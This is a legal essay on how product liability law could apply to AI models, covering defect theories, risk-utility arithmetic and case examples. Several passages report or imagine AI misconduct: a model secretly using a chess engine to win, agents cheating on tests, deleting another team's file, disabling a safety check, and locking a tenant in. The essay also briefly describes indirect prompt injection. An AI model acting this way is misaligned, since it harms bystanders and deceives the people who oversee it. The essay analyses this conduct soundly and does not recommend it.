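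Faulty instructions can also create a manufacturing defect. In a statement quoted by Engadget, xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a code change that made Grok "deviate from its intended behavior". In a longer account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, xAI blamed three of the restored instructions, including the lines about political correctness and tone and one to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI found that these lines made Grok set aside its core values to give an engaging answer and reinforce whatever a user had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech. If that account is right, every copy of Grok on X ran for 16 hours on instructions that xAI had discarded, and the case for a manufacturing defect is good.

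However, over the 4 July weekend, days before the posts, xAI had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI's owner, Elon Musk, also said at the time that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which sounds like a trait of the model. To the extent that the posts came from xAI's instruction or from the model's tendency to comply, the defect was in the design.

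A company in xAI's position has an awkward choice. For its reputation, the best explanation is that the whole thing was an accident. Under section 2(a), however, that explanation comes close to admitting liability, while a company that says it meant its chatbot to work that way can at least argue that the design was reasonable. (xAI had little at stake here, because product law offers hardly any compensation for insults.)

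### What counts as the intended design

A court can compare an axle with its design drawing. For a model, a court could take the intended design to be the standard release (the weights and code that the developer shipped), the developer's plan for building and running the model, or the model's behaviour specification. This choice determines the outcome of most cases, as the table shows.

| Fault | Departs from the standard release? | Departs from the plan? | Departs from the intended behaviour? |
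|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's misconfigured servers (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's restored instructions (2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code's memory bug (2026) | No | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default (2026) | No | No | No |

The memory bug repeatedly cleared Claude's old reasoning, which was meant to be cleared only once. Anthropic later called the lower reasoning default the wrong trade-off, but a bad decision that works as intended is not a manufacturing defect under any interpretation.

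Every misaligned act departs from the design if the design is the behaviour specification, whereas almost nothing does if the design is the standard release. OpenAI's Model Spec shows how far treating the specification as the design could go. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A claimant could fairly say that no car maker has ever published a plainer statement of its intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) even recommends a public target as a way for people to tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

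OpenAI has also tested how often its models comply with the Spec, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 points in an earlier version (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Another model graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, or all but about 77. Guo and Wolfe caution that the absolute scores mean little, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. In one prompt, a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A model that writes all three departs from the Spec. This would injure no one, but if the Spec is the intended design, it is a manufacturing defect in the same sense as encouragement to commit suicide.

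OpenAI would reply that the Spec is a target. It usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do, and said in March 2026 that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. It said the same of the October version, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Such an announcement would help a car maker whose drawings were for next year's car, but not one whose cars failed to match their own drawings.

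OpenAI's reasons for the gap deserve different treatment. Sometimes the Spec has changed since the model was trained, so the new text was never that model's design. Sometimes training accidentally teaches a model the opposite of what the Spec requires, which OpenAI treats as "a serious bug" and which most resembles a contaminated batch. In other cases, the training never covered the situation, or the model learned to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then failed in a new situation. These last two failures are limits of the training method itself and are hard to call errors in carrying it out.

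OpenAI's earlier Model Spec distinguished a model's misaligned goals from its errors of execution. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October version groups both as failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction. A court that treated the Spec as the model's intended design would not need the distinction, because both kinds of failure depart from that design.

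The developer's plan seems the best of the three readings. It rightly groups the reversed reward and Grok's discarded instructions with the contaminated batch as manufacturing defects, and leaves GPT-4o's sycophancy to the rules on design. In practice, though, the plan is mostly in the developer's private files, and if it is vague, few failures will count as departures from it.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

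In July 2026, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that the Third Restatement leads courts to the broadest reading. He is the reporter, or chief drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his views may matter more than most.

Lawyers widely assume that section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts was written with manufacturing defects in mind. On that assumption, the Third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the design, and so from what the manufacturer evidently intended. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the Third Restatement also treats a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's intent. This made the older test in section 402A, which depended on what consumers expect, look redundant.

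Comparing a product with its intended design works well enough for an airbag. Its maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it inflates as specified and the passenger is still injured, it has not malfunctioned. But developers typically write safety goals for AI as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The safe outcome is then the intended design, and every crash or harmful answer departs from it. The developer becomes strictly liable for each failure, even if it took great care and nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax, because any imperfect safety measure makes the developer liable.

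Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers a year, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 990 of them. On this logic, the other ten are malfunctions because they depart from the developer's goal of blocking dangerous answers, and the developer pays for any injuries they cause. It pays even if no reasonable filter could have caught them, in which case the injuries are *residual harm*, the harm that remains after a developer has taken every precaution the law requires. If a rival never tried to filter its chatbot's answers, its 1,000 dangerous answers would not depart from any such goal, so people injured by them would have to prove a design defect.

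How much this liability discourages safety depends on whether the rival's victims can win a design defect claim. The first developer's filter is strong evidence that a safer design existed. If the victims can use it to win, the rival pays for the injuries from 990 answers and the careful developer pays for those from ten, so adding the filter still saves a great deal of money. If design claims are too expensive or too difficult to bring, the rival pays nothing and the careful developer pays more than the rival despite having the safer product.

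It also matters whether developers write their goals as outcomes. Much of the October 2026 Model Spec concerns conduct. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That is close to the standard of reasonable care in negligence law. A model that takes account of foreseeable consequences can still contribute to an injury without departing from the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, also acknowledged that the model's behaviour alone could not remove every risk.

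A claimant could find stronger support in the Spec's preamble. As of March 2026, it included the goal of preventing OpenAI's models "from causing serious harm to users or others", which is an outcome. OpenAI maintains that the preamble describes the company's aims and is not a direct instruction to the model. The Spec's firm boundaries are rules of conduct, but they still create a smaller version of Geistfeld's problem, because a model that breaks one has departed from the Spec no matter how well OpenAI trained it.

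Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A as he reads it. Building on historical work by the scholar Michael Green, he argues that the section rests on a tort version of *warranty*, a seller's implied promise about how its goods will perform. A warranty under contract law may protect only people who dealt with the seller, the seller can often disclaim it, and a buyer who fails to give notice of the problem may lose the claim. The tort version has none of these limits. It treats a product as defective if the product malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations, even if it matches its blueprint.

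A court would then decide whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to catch everything, so ten misses in 1,000 would not automatically count as ten malfunctions, and the tax would disappear.

### What people expect of a model

Geistfeld's solution relies on the *consumer-expectations test*, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The commentary on section 402A uses whiskey as an example. Good whiskey is not defective, because everybody knows that it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, is defective. The Third Restatement no longer treats the test as a separate standard for design defects, but some states still use it. Since *Tincher*,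 a claimant in Pennsylvania can rely on either consumer expectations or a weighing of the product's risks and costs.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court restricted the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, but they have no particular idea how its frame should deform in a collision at an odd angle.

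Hardly anyone expects a homework helper to encourage suicide, or an assistant with access to a bank account to empty it, just as hardly anyone expects a car to explode. It is harder to say what people expect when failures are less dramatic. Most users know that chatbots get things wrong, but few could say how often, and the error rate changes with each version and each kind of question. A test based on expectations must also account for users seeing one answer at a time. Someone may accept that a chatbot makes one error in every thousand answers about medicines and still not expect an error in the answer they are reading.

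The test works especially badly for sycophancy. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o did not noticeably disappoint most users, because people tend to think an adviser who flatters them has good judgement. OpenAI could compare the model to good whiskey, which is pleasant for most people and dangerous for a few, but users did not generally know what the update could do to them, as drinkers do with whiskey.

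Warnings raise a further difficulty because they change what people expect. Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. If that notice lowered expectations enough to defeat a claim, a developer could reduce its liability by writing a stronger warning instead of improving its model, and the developer of the worst model would gain the most. Geistfeld requires the warning to be adequate, which should rule out a notice that omits what goes wrong or how often. But a man with delusions may be unable to act on even a precise warning that the chatbot tends to agree with him, and the neighbour he attacks will not have seen it.

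The EU directive avoids this problem by not allowing a warning to cure a defect. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer should similarly adopt a reasonable safer design where one exists, not merely warn. Geistfeld's approach needs such a minimum standard too, and it cannot be based on expectations because the warning lowers them.

### Inferring the fault from the failure

A claimant may be able to avoid much of this argument by using the *malfunction doctrine*. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, a court can infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of a specific fault, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes do not fully explain this one. For example, if a nearly new blender shatters while somebody is making a milkshake, the owner does not have to identify the flaw that caused it.

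Most malfunction cases involve manufacturing defects, but the Restatement's commentary extends the doctrine to an aircraft whose design makes its wings fall off in normal flight, a fault that all aircraft of that type would share. This extension helps claimants in cases of model-wide failure because they don't need to know whether the fault came from a server, a prompt or the weights. The court also doesn't have to decide what the model's intended design is.

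Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence, which would also cover models that are not products. Negligence law already has a related doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic case, a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. In one version, the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. This helps little with models, because a careful developer may have as much control as a careless one. In the other version, the accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers this version but thinks judges need more guidance on which kinds of model behaviour qualify.

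He suggests two tests, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and the act would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties. A claimant who met either test would get to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

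Ramakrishnan's main practical reason is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Many independent specialists used to work for these developers, and some probably still own shares in them. The organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on the developers for access, and academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

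The drawback is that a claimant who can win without investigating has less reason to investigate. Negligence suits can expose internal warnings and rushed decisions, and the bad publicity may deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks it unfair to make a person with a strong claim pay for an inquiry that benefits everyone else. He also expects many claimants to investigate anyway. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to, claims that OpenAI rushed the chatbot out despite objections from some of its safety researchers. Proof that a developer knew of a serious risk might justify punitive damages, which gives claimants a financial reason to look for it.

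The inference of carelessness is only as good as the link between carelessness and the failure. Suppose careless developers account for a share q of all use of AI models, and their models fail in a particular way k times as often as those of careful developers. The share of these failures that come from careless developers is

P = qk / (qk + 1 − q)

If careless developers account for a fifth of use and their models fail ten times as often as careful developers' models, about 71% of failures come from careless developers, so a jury that infers carelessness from a failure will usually be right. If their models fail only 1.5 times as often, the figure is about 27%, and the jury will usually be wrong. For a given share of use, the figure depends on how much reasonable care reduces the failure rate, not on whether failures happen once in a thousand uses or once in a billion.

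### A locked door and a wrong answer

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to collect rent and control a building's locks. A tenant falls behind, and the agent locks her in her flat until she pays. She breaks an ankle climbing out of a window. In a second case, a chatbot tells a man that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge, and he gets food poisoning. Assume both systems count as products.

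The tenant has a good case under the malfunction doctrine. Agents that work properly do not imprison people, so a court could infer a defect, provided she can deal with other explanations. If the landlord told the agent to keep her inside, or a hacker took control of it, the model may have had no defect. If she proves the defect and that it caused her harm, the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

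She would also satisfy both of Ramakrishnan's tests. A person who did what the agent did would commit false imprisonment, and people clearly expect a rent collector not to lock them in. The inference of carelessness is also strong, because a careful developer can do a lot to prevent this: train agents to refuse such actions, test them with access to locks, and require a person's approval. But because this is a negligence claim, the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken all these precautions.

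Applying the crime test is complicated because false imprisonment normally requires intent. A caretaker who locks a door without realising anyone is inside has not committed the crime. The court would need a way to tell whether the agent's act was more like the caretaker's mistake or a deliberate detention. If the agent had sent a message demanding payment before it opened the door, the court could probably decide without a theory of machine intention.

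The man with food poisoning has a much weaker case. Every developer's models make factual errors, even when they work as designed, so a wrong answer about rice is not the kind of event that ordinarily shows a defect. An honest mistake about food storage is also not a crime or an intentional tort. He might argue that the answer violated a clear safety expectation, and he would have a decent chance if the developer had sold the chatbot as a food-safety adviser. For a general chatbot, he would probably need evidence of a particular fault or of carelessness. But under the broadest reading of section 2(a), he could recover without such evidence if the developer's specification required accurate answers.

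His case would be stronger if the answer about rice had a few Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence. Anthropic's misconfigured servers produced output like that, which is unlike an ordinary factual error. A court could then more easily infer that something had gone wrong in that copy, but he would still need to show that the same fault had produced the wrong number of days.

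## Design defects and the risk-utility test

The man who got food poisoning can also argue that the chatbot's design was bad, even if the chatbot worked exactly as its developer planned. People harmed by the sycophantic GPT-4o would need to make the same kind of claim.

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks through "the adoption of a reasonable alternative design", and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Purvis (2014), in *Alternative approaches to alternative design*, calls this the most notable and controversial feature of the Restatement. The man with food poisoning would therefore have to propose a specific alternative, not just say that chatbots ought to know more about rice. He might argue that the developer should have made the chatbot look up official guidance before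 it answered questions about storing food. He would probably need an expert to testify that this was practical when the developer supplied the model, though he would not have to build such a chatbot.

The Restatement's commentary lists the main factors for comparing the two designs. A court can consider how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm is, what warnings came with the product, and what consumers expected of it, including expectations created by the seller's advertising. It can also consider how the alternative would change the product's cost, performance, upkeep and appearance, and whether it would reduce consumers' choice of products. The effect of liability on the company's earnings is not a factor.

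California can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man hurt while operating a high-lift loader on a building site argued that the loader should have had outriggers to steady it. The California Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. One is the consumer-expectations test, which the same court later restricted in *Soule*. The other is to prove that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under this second test, the jury weighs much the same factors as under the Restatement, including whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

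That burden could decide a case about a model, because the developer knows which training runs it tried, what they cost and how users reacted, while the claimant starts with little more than a transcript. Minnesota law requires less of claimants than the Restatement does. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) explains that a feasible alternative is not part of the basic case a claimant must prove in Minnesota.

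Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the requirement they helped draft as the Restatement's reporters. They argue that most American courts already imposed it, and that consumer expectations cannot work as the only test of a design. Clune (2024) objects that the requirement lets judges end a case before a jury weighs the factors. Both arguments have some force for AI. Without an alternative to compare, a jury has little besides the injury by which to judge the design, but a judge who demands a detailed alternative too early will dismiss claims whose best evidence is still on the developer's servers.

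### The test as arithmetic

Courts seldom write the comparison as a formula, but they could. Let N be the number of uses in a year that carry the risk, p0 the chance that one of them injures someone under the existing design, p1 the same chance under the alternative, and L the average loss per injury. The design is defective if

added cost of the alternative < N × (p0 − p1) × L

The added cost includes any usefulness people lose because of the change. The right-hand side is the fall in H, the expected harm. Judge Learned Hand used a similar formula for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour.

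Suppose people have 200 million conversations a year with a chatbot about which medicines they can safely combine. Two conversations in every million lead to an injury, with an average loss of $1.5 million. That makes 400 injuries and $600 million in losses a year.

The developer could adopt Fix A, further training that makes the chatbot ask what else a person takes. Fix A costs $150 million a year: $40 million for engineers and computing, and $110 million in lost usefulness, because conversations take longer and the chatbot declines some questions it used to answer well. The developer could then add Fix B, a second model that checks every answer, for a further $200 million.

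| Design | Injuries per million conversations | Injuries a year | Loss a year | Added cost of this step | Loss this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 400 | $600 million | – | – |
| With Fix A | 0.5 | 100 | $150 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| With Fixes A and B | 0.1 | 20 | $30 million | $200 million | $120 million |

Fix A costs $500,000 for each injury it prevents, a third of the $1.5 million average loss, so a developer that leaves it out sells a defective product. Fix B costs $2.5 million for each further injury it prevents, so the law does not require it. A developer that adopts only Fix A still injures about 100 people a year. None of them can win by arguing that the developer should have adopted Fix B, and their $150 million in losses is residual harm.

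The result depends on the court assessing each fix separately. Together the fixes cost $350 million and prevent $570 million of losses, so a claimant could present them as one alternative design that easily passes the test. But most of the benefit comes from Fix A, and a court that accepted the package would in effect require Fix B, which costs more than it saves.

The right comparison is between the 75 cents that Fix A costs per conversation and the $2.25 of expected loss it prevents. A developer's lawyer might mistakenly tell the jury that nobody spends $150 million to prevent a $1.5 million injury. That compares the cost of protecting everyone with one person's loss, and leaves out the other 299 injuries that Fix A would prevent each year. The claimant's lawyer can make the opposite mistake by asking whether a life is worth less than 75 cents, which compares the cost of protecting one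 conversation with the full loss from an injury.

Whether a fix is worth its cost also depends on how much the model is used. The $40 million of work is a fixed cost, while the lost usefulness grows by 55 cents with each conversation. On these figures, Fix A is worth its cost only above about 24 million conversations a year, so a small developer could lawfully sell a chatbot that would be defective if a large developer sold it. That seems hard on the small developer's customers. But many small companies license a large developer's model, and N should then be the number of conversations across all the products that use that model.

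Doing this calculation may expose a company to punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's managers had weighed lives against profits and put off inexpensive repairs. Because the repairs were cheap, Ford would have failed an honest version of the test anyway. But a jury may not distinguish between a company that got the calculation wrong and one that got it right and decided against a repair like Fix B.

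The $110 million of lost usefulness is the least certain figure in the example. Engineers can add up what they spend, but no one records a dollar value for a slightly worse conversation. GPT-4o shows this difficulty, because the users who tried the sycophantic version before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI could count their lost enjoyment as a cost of the less flattering design, but not the revenue it might lose if they chatted less. A court might reasonably give that enjoyment little weight, since flattery pleases people partly by misleading them about themselves.

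### Judging a whole fleet by its average

In 2017, nine years before his paper on the perfection tax, Geistfeld proposed a simpler way to judge the design of driverless cars. When a person drives, a court can examine the person's conduct. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023) describes the case of Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 when Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck. Brown had kept his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip despite seven warnings from the car, and Pankey treats the crash as an ordinary negligence case.

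Geistfeld argues that one operating system drives every car in a fully driverless fleet, so the system is in effect a single driver with a very long record. A court should therefore judge its design on the record of the whole fleet, not on the details of one crash. If testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars, its design is reasonably safe. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's annual insurance premium.

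Geistfeld would keep strict liability for broken hardware and programming errors and, with a caveat, for hacking. He wanted federal regulators to adopt the testing and disclosure rules so that manufacturers would face the same obligations in every state. Pankey supported the plan but doubted that the road-safety regulator would adopt it soon.

The argument carries over well to models, whose copies share weights as the cars share software. Because one bad answer may be a fluke, the record of a hundred million conversations is a better guide to what the design tends to do. The benchmark carries over less well, because driverless cars can be compared with conventional ones, but a companion chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager at three in the morning has no obvious human equivalent.

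Even where a human comparison exists, a chatbot that is twice as safe as people can still fail the risk-utility test, because section 2(b) compares it with a better chatbot. Suppose telephone advisers injure five people for every million conversations about medicines. The original chatbot injures two per million, so it is two and a half times as safe and meets Geistfeld's benchmark. But it lacks Fix A, which would prevent 300 injuries a year for a third of what those injuries cost.

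According to company figures in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, over more than 220 million driverless miles. That makes them between five and six times as safe, well above Geistfeld's benchmark. But some of those cars had the school-bus fault, which Waymo could correct with a software update. Waymo could still be liable under Geistfeld's scheme if a court saw the fault as a programming error rather than a limit of a program that worked. With a model, that is about as hard to decide as whether the model departed from its intended design.

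### A model that is safe on average and fails one group

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the product is dangerous. Suppose the medicines chatbot injures 0.5 people per million conversations in English but 20 per million in Haitian Creole, because it misreads the way Creole speakers describe doses. If 2% of conversations are in Creole, the overall rate is 0.89 per million. That is less than a fifth of the telephone advisers' rate, but a conversation with the chatbot in Creole is four times as likely to cause an injury as a call to the advisers.

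This kind of pattern is likely because computers fail differently from people. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites the law professor Matthew Wansley's observation that driverless cars will make errors human drivers would not. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the related objection that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The objection is, if anything, stronger for driverless cars, because patients agree to join a trial and doctors watch them closely, while pedestrians never agreed to anything.

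Geistfeld replies that a manufacturer has a duty to treat consumers and bystanders equally when it designs the car and its software, and would be liable in negligence if it did not, however good its average performance. A car maker could not, for example, protect its passengers by programming the car to take more risks with cyclists. Creole speakers who use a chatbot are consumers, so the duty in that form does not obviously protect them from a developer that favours its other customers. Extending the duty to them would be natural, though, because in both cases the company improves its average performance in a way that harms people who gain nothing from the improvement.

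The risk-utility test often protects a group like Creole speakers without any extra duty, because the court compares a particular fix with the injuries it would prevent. The chatbot has four million Creole conversations a year, 2 per cent of its 200 million. If better training data would cut the injury rate in those conversations from 20 to 1 per million, it would prevent 76 injuries and $114 million of losses a year. If that data would cost $10 million, omitting it is a defect, even though the chatbot has an excellent record in English.

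If there were only 20,000 Creole conversations a year, the same fix would prevent $570,000 of losses and still cost $10 million. The test would not require it, even though each speaker would face the same danger as before. An equal-treatment duty would matter here, but the developer could meet it without spending the $10 million by having the model refuse to discuss medicines in Creole and send people to a pharmacist instead.

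Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposed a rule in June 2026 that addresses the same problem. Before full commercial use, driverless cars would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse than them in any operating environment. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal, says that Waymo already meets the ten-times standard, though its 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes falls short of it.

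The newsletter is more persuasive about the second half of the rule. Smaller environments produce fewer crashes, which makes it harder to tell a dangerous system from an unlucky one. With 20,000 Creole conversations, the chatbot would injure someone about once every two and a half years. Changing Lanes suggests judging systems in small environments on more common events, such as minor crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be wrong doses, whether or not anyone took them.

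### Finding a safer design

An earlier version of the same model is often the claimant's best alternative design. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update so quickly that it could hardly argue that a less sycophantic model was impossible or ruinously expensive. The earlier version also had a long record of public use. OpenAI could still argue that the update improved other things, and a court would have to count the loss of those improvements as a disadvantage of going back.

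If the fault has always been there, the claimant may propose further training. It is harder to prove that this would have worked, because the better model does not exist yet. No one can calculate from a training plan how a model will behave, as an engineer can calculate from a drawing what load an axle will carry. The claimant's expert could try the method on a model with public weights, though the developer would reply that its own model is larger and different. The developer's files are a better source. If its researchers tried the training on a small scale and it worked, the claimant has most of the evidence she needs.

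A filter is easier to evaluate because it is separate from the model. An expert can run it on saved conversations and count both the dangerous answers it stops and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Even a good filter can block many harmless answers. If it does so in 1% of 200 million conversations a year, it wrongly withholds help in two million of them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers took. That is sensible if the court also looks at how the filter performs, since a developer can install one that catches very little.

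Sometimes adding a line of instructions is enough to change a model's behavior. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra had to show its ability to beat the best chess programs. In all 20 games, Astra used a strong chess program available on the same computer without saying so. Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking. In five more attempts, Astra lost without ever using the program.

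If two sentences of instructions can stop a dangerous behaviour, almost any resulting injury is enough to make leaving them out a defect. But five attempts are too few to show that the instruction is reliable, since a model that still cheated 40% of the time would have about an 8% chance of behaving five times in a row. Hoang also knew exactly which behaviour to prevent, as does a claimant who drafts an instruction after an accident, whereas the developer had to write its instructions beforehand. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable ways to cheat in computing tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, so that researchers can see whether an instruction also works against tricks its author did not anticipate. A claimant would do well to test a proposed instruction in the same way.

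The simplest alternative design removes a feature. Character Technologies could have stopped its Characters from holding romantic conversations, and a developer can remove an agent's access to a bank account. This is feasible, but users lose everything the feature gave them. A convertible is more dangerous than the same car with a steel roof, yet no court requires manufacturers to add one, because the buyers wanted a convertible. The same argument applies to lonely adults who want a romantic chatbot, but it is much weaker for a 14-year-old. A claimant should therefore propose removing the feature only for minors, which keeps most of its value and avoids most of the harm.

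### What a rival's model proves

Competitors' products are common evidence in design cases. If every other ladder maker fits rubber feet, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that they are impractical. At the start of December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, which could serve as similar evidence against AI developers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, crossed a boundary or reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store,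 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash controls the pumps at a water plant, disables a safety check to meet a target, and floods a worker's house. The worker could cite Astra's 0.8% as proof that Google could have made an agent that cheats less. The gap between the two agents is far too large to be luck. It shows that such an agent was possible by the time of the test, which rebuts any argument that all agents behave like this.

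It does not prove that Google knew how to build one. Engineers at a car company can take a rival's brakes apart, but Google cannot inspect Astra's weights, and OpenAI does not publish everything about its training. Google's own Gemini 4 models are better evidence for the worker, since Google cannot claim that it didn't know how they were trained. Gray Swan dates its reports on Neon and Hydrogen to November 2026, so if Google sold Flash to the plant in the spring, the worker would have to show that the better methods were already available then. Google could also argue that Flash is one of its faster, cheaper models, and that a plant willing to pay more could have bought a better one.

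The worker's lawyers also need to connect the test with the accident. None of the 25 scenarios was set in the water plant, and a rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the plant ran a team of agents, Astra's rate there might have been much worse than 0.8%.

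Small differences in the rankings prove very little. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's score as 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a claimant could not rely on the gap between its score and Neon's. The rankings also change with the hazard being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A water plant has reason to care about these attacks too, and the worker cannot combine one model's honesty with another's resistance to attack unless someone could have built a model with both.

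No one has a model that never cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A claimant can reasonably hold a developer to what a comparable model had achieved on comparable work, at a similar price, by the date of sale. Based on the Gray Swan figures, that argument is promising against Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash but weak against most of the models near the top.

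### Side effects in a general-purpose model

Unlike strengthening a truck's axle, which doesn't affect its radio, further training changes weights that a model uses for everything, so a fix for one danger can create another. Under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative design is not good enough if it would have prevented the claimant's injury but introduced equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

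Suppose Fix A makes the chatbot more hesitant about health in general, so it is less likely to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance. If the chatbot has a billion other health conversations a year and the fix causes one extra injury in every four million, that adds 250 injuries and $375 million of losses. Fix A still prevents $450 million of losses from combined medicines, but its net benefit falls to $75 million, half of what it costs. The law would then no longer require Fix A, even though most tests would not detect such a small increase in injuries.

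Developers could abuse this argument, because they can always suggest that a fix might have broken something else. Under *Barker* they would have to prove it. Under the Restatement the claimant has to show that the alternative was reasonable overall, which in practice means asking the developer for its tests of similar changes. If the developer has trained hundreds of versions and cannot produce one that showed the claimed side effect, a jury should be sceptical of the claim.

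A design change can also have good side effects. Faisal reports that Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that holds for commercial models, training an agent not to cheat on its coding tests may also prevent harm that nobody was looking for, and the claimant should count the prevented injuries among the benefits. A narrower fix leaves both sides less to guess about side effects. For example, a filter that runs only when someone mentions two medicines does not affect the ambulance advice.

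### Failures that nobody can fix

Some failures have no known fix that a developer could reasonably adopt. Every chatbot sometimes states falsehoods with confidence, and no developer has found a way to stop this entirely without making the chatbot useless. Under section 2(b), a claimant injured by such a failure ordinarily loses, even if the failure injures thousands of people. Arguing that the developer should have withdrawn the chatbot does not help the claimant, because withdrawing a product is not an alternative design.

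The Restatement's commentary leaves room for an exception. A few courts have suggested that a manufacturer should be liable without proof of an alternative design if its own design is "manifestly unreasonable" because it has so little social value and is so dangerous. The commentary's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure a child. Soft pellets would be safer, but they wouldn't satisfy buyers who want the realism of hard ones. A court could still decide that the realism isn't worth the injuries.

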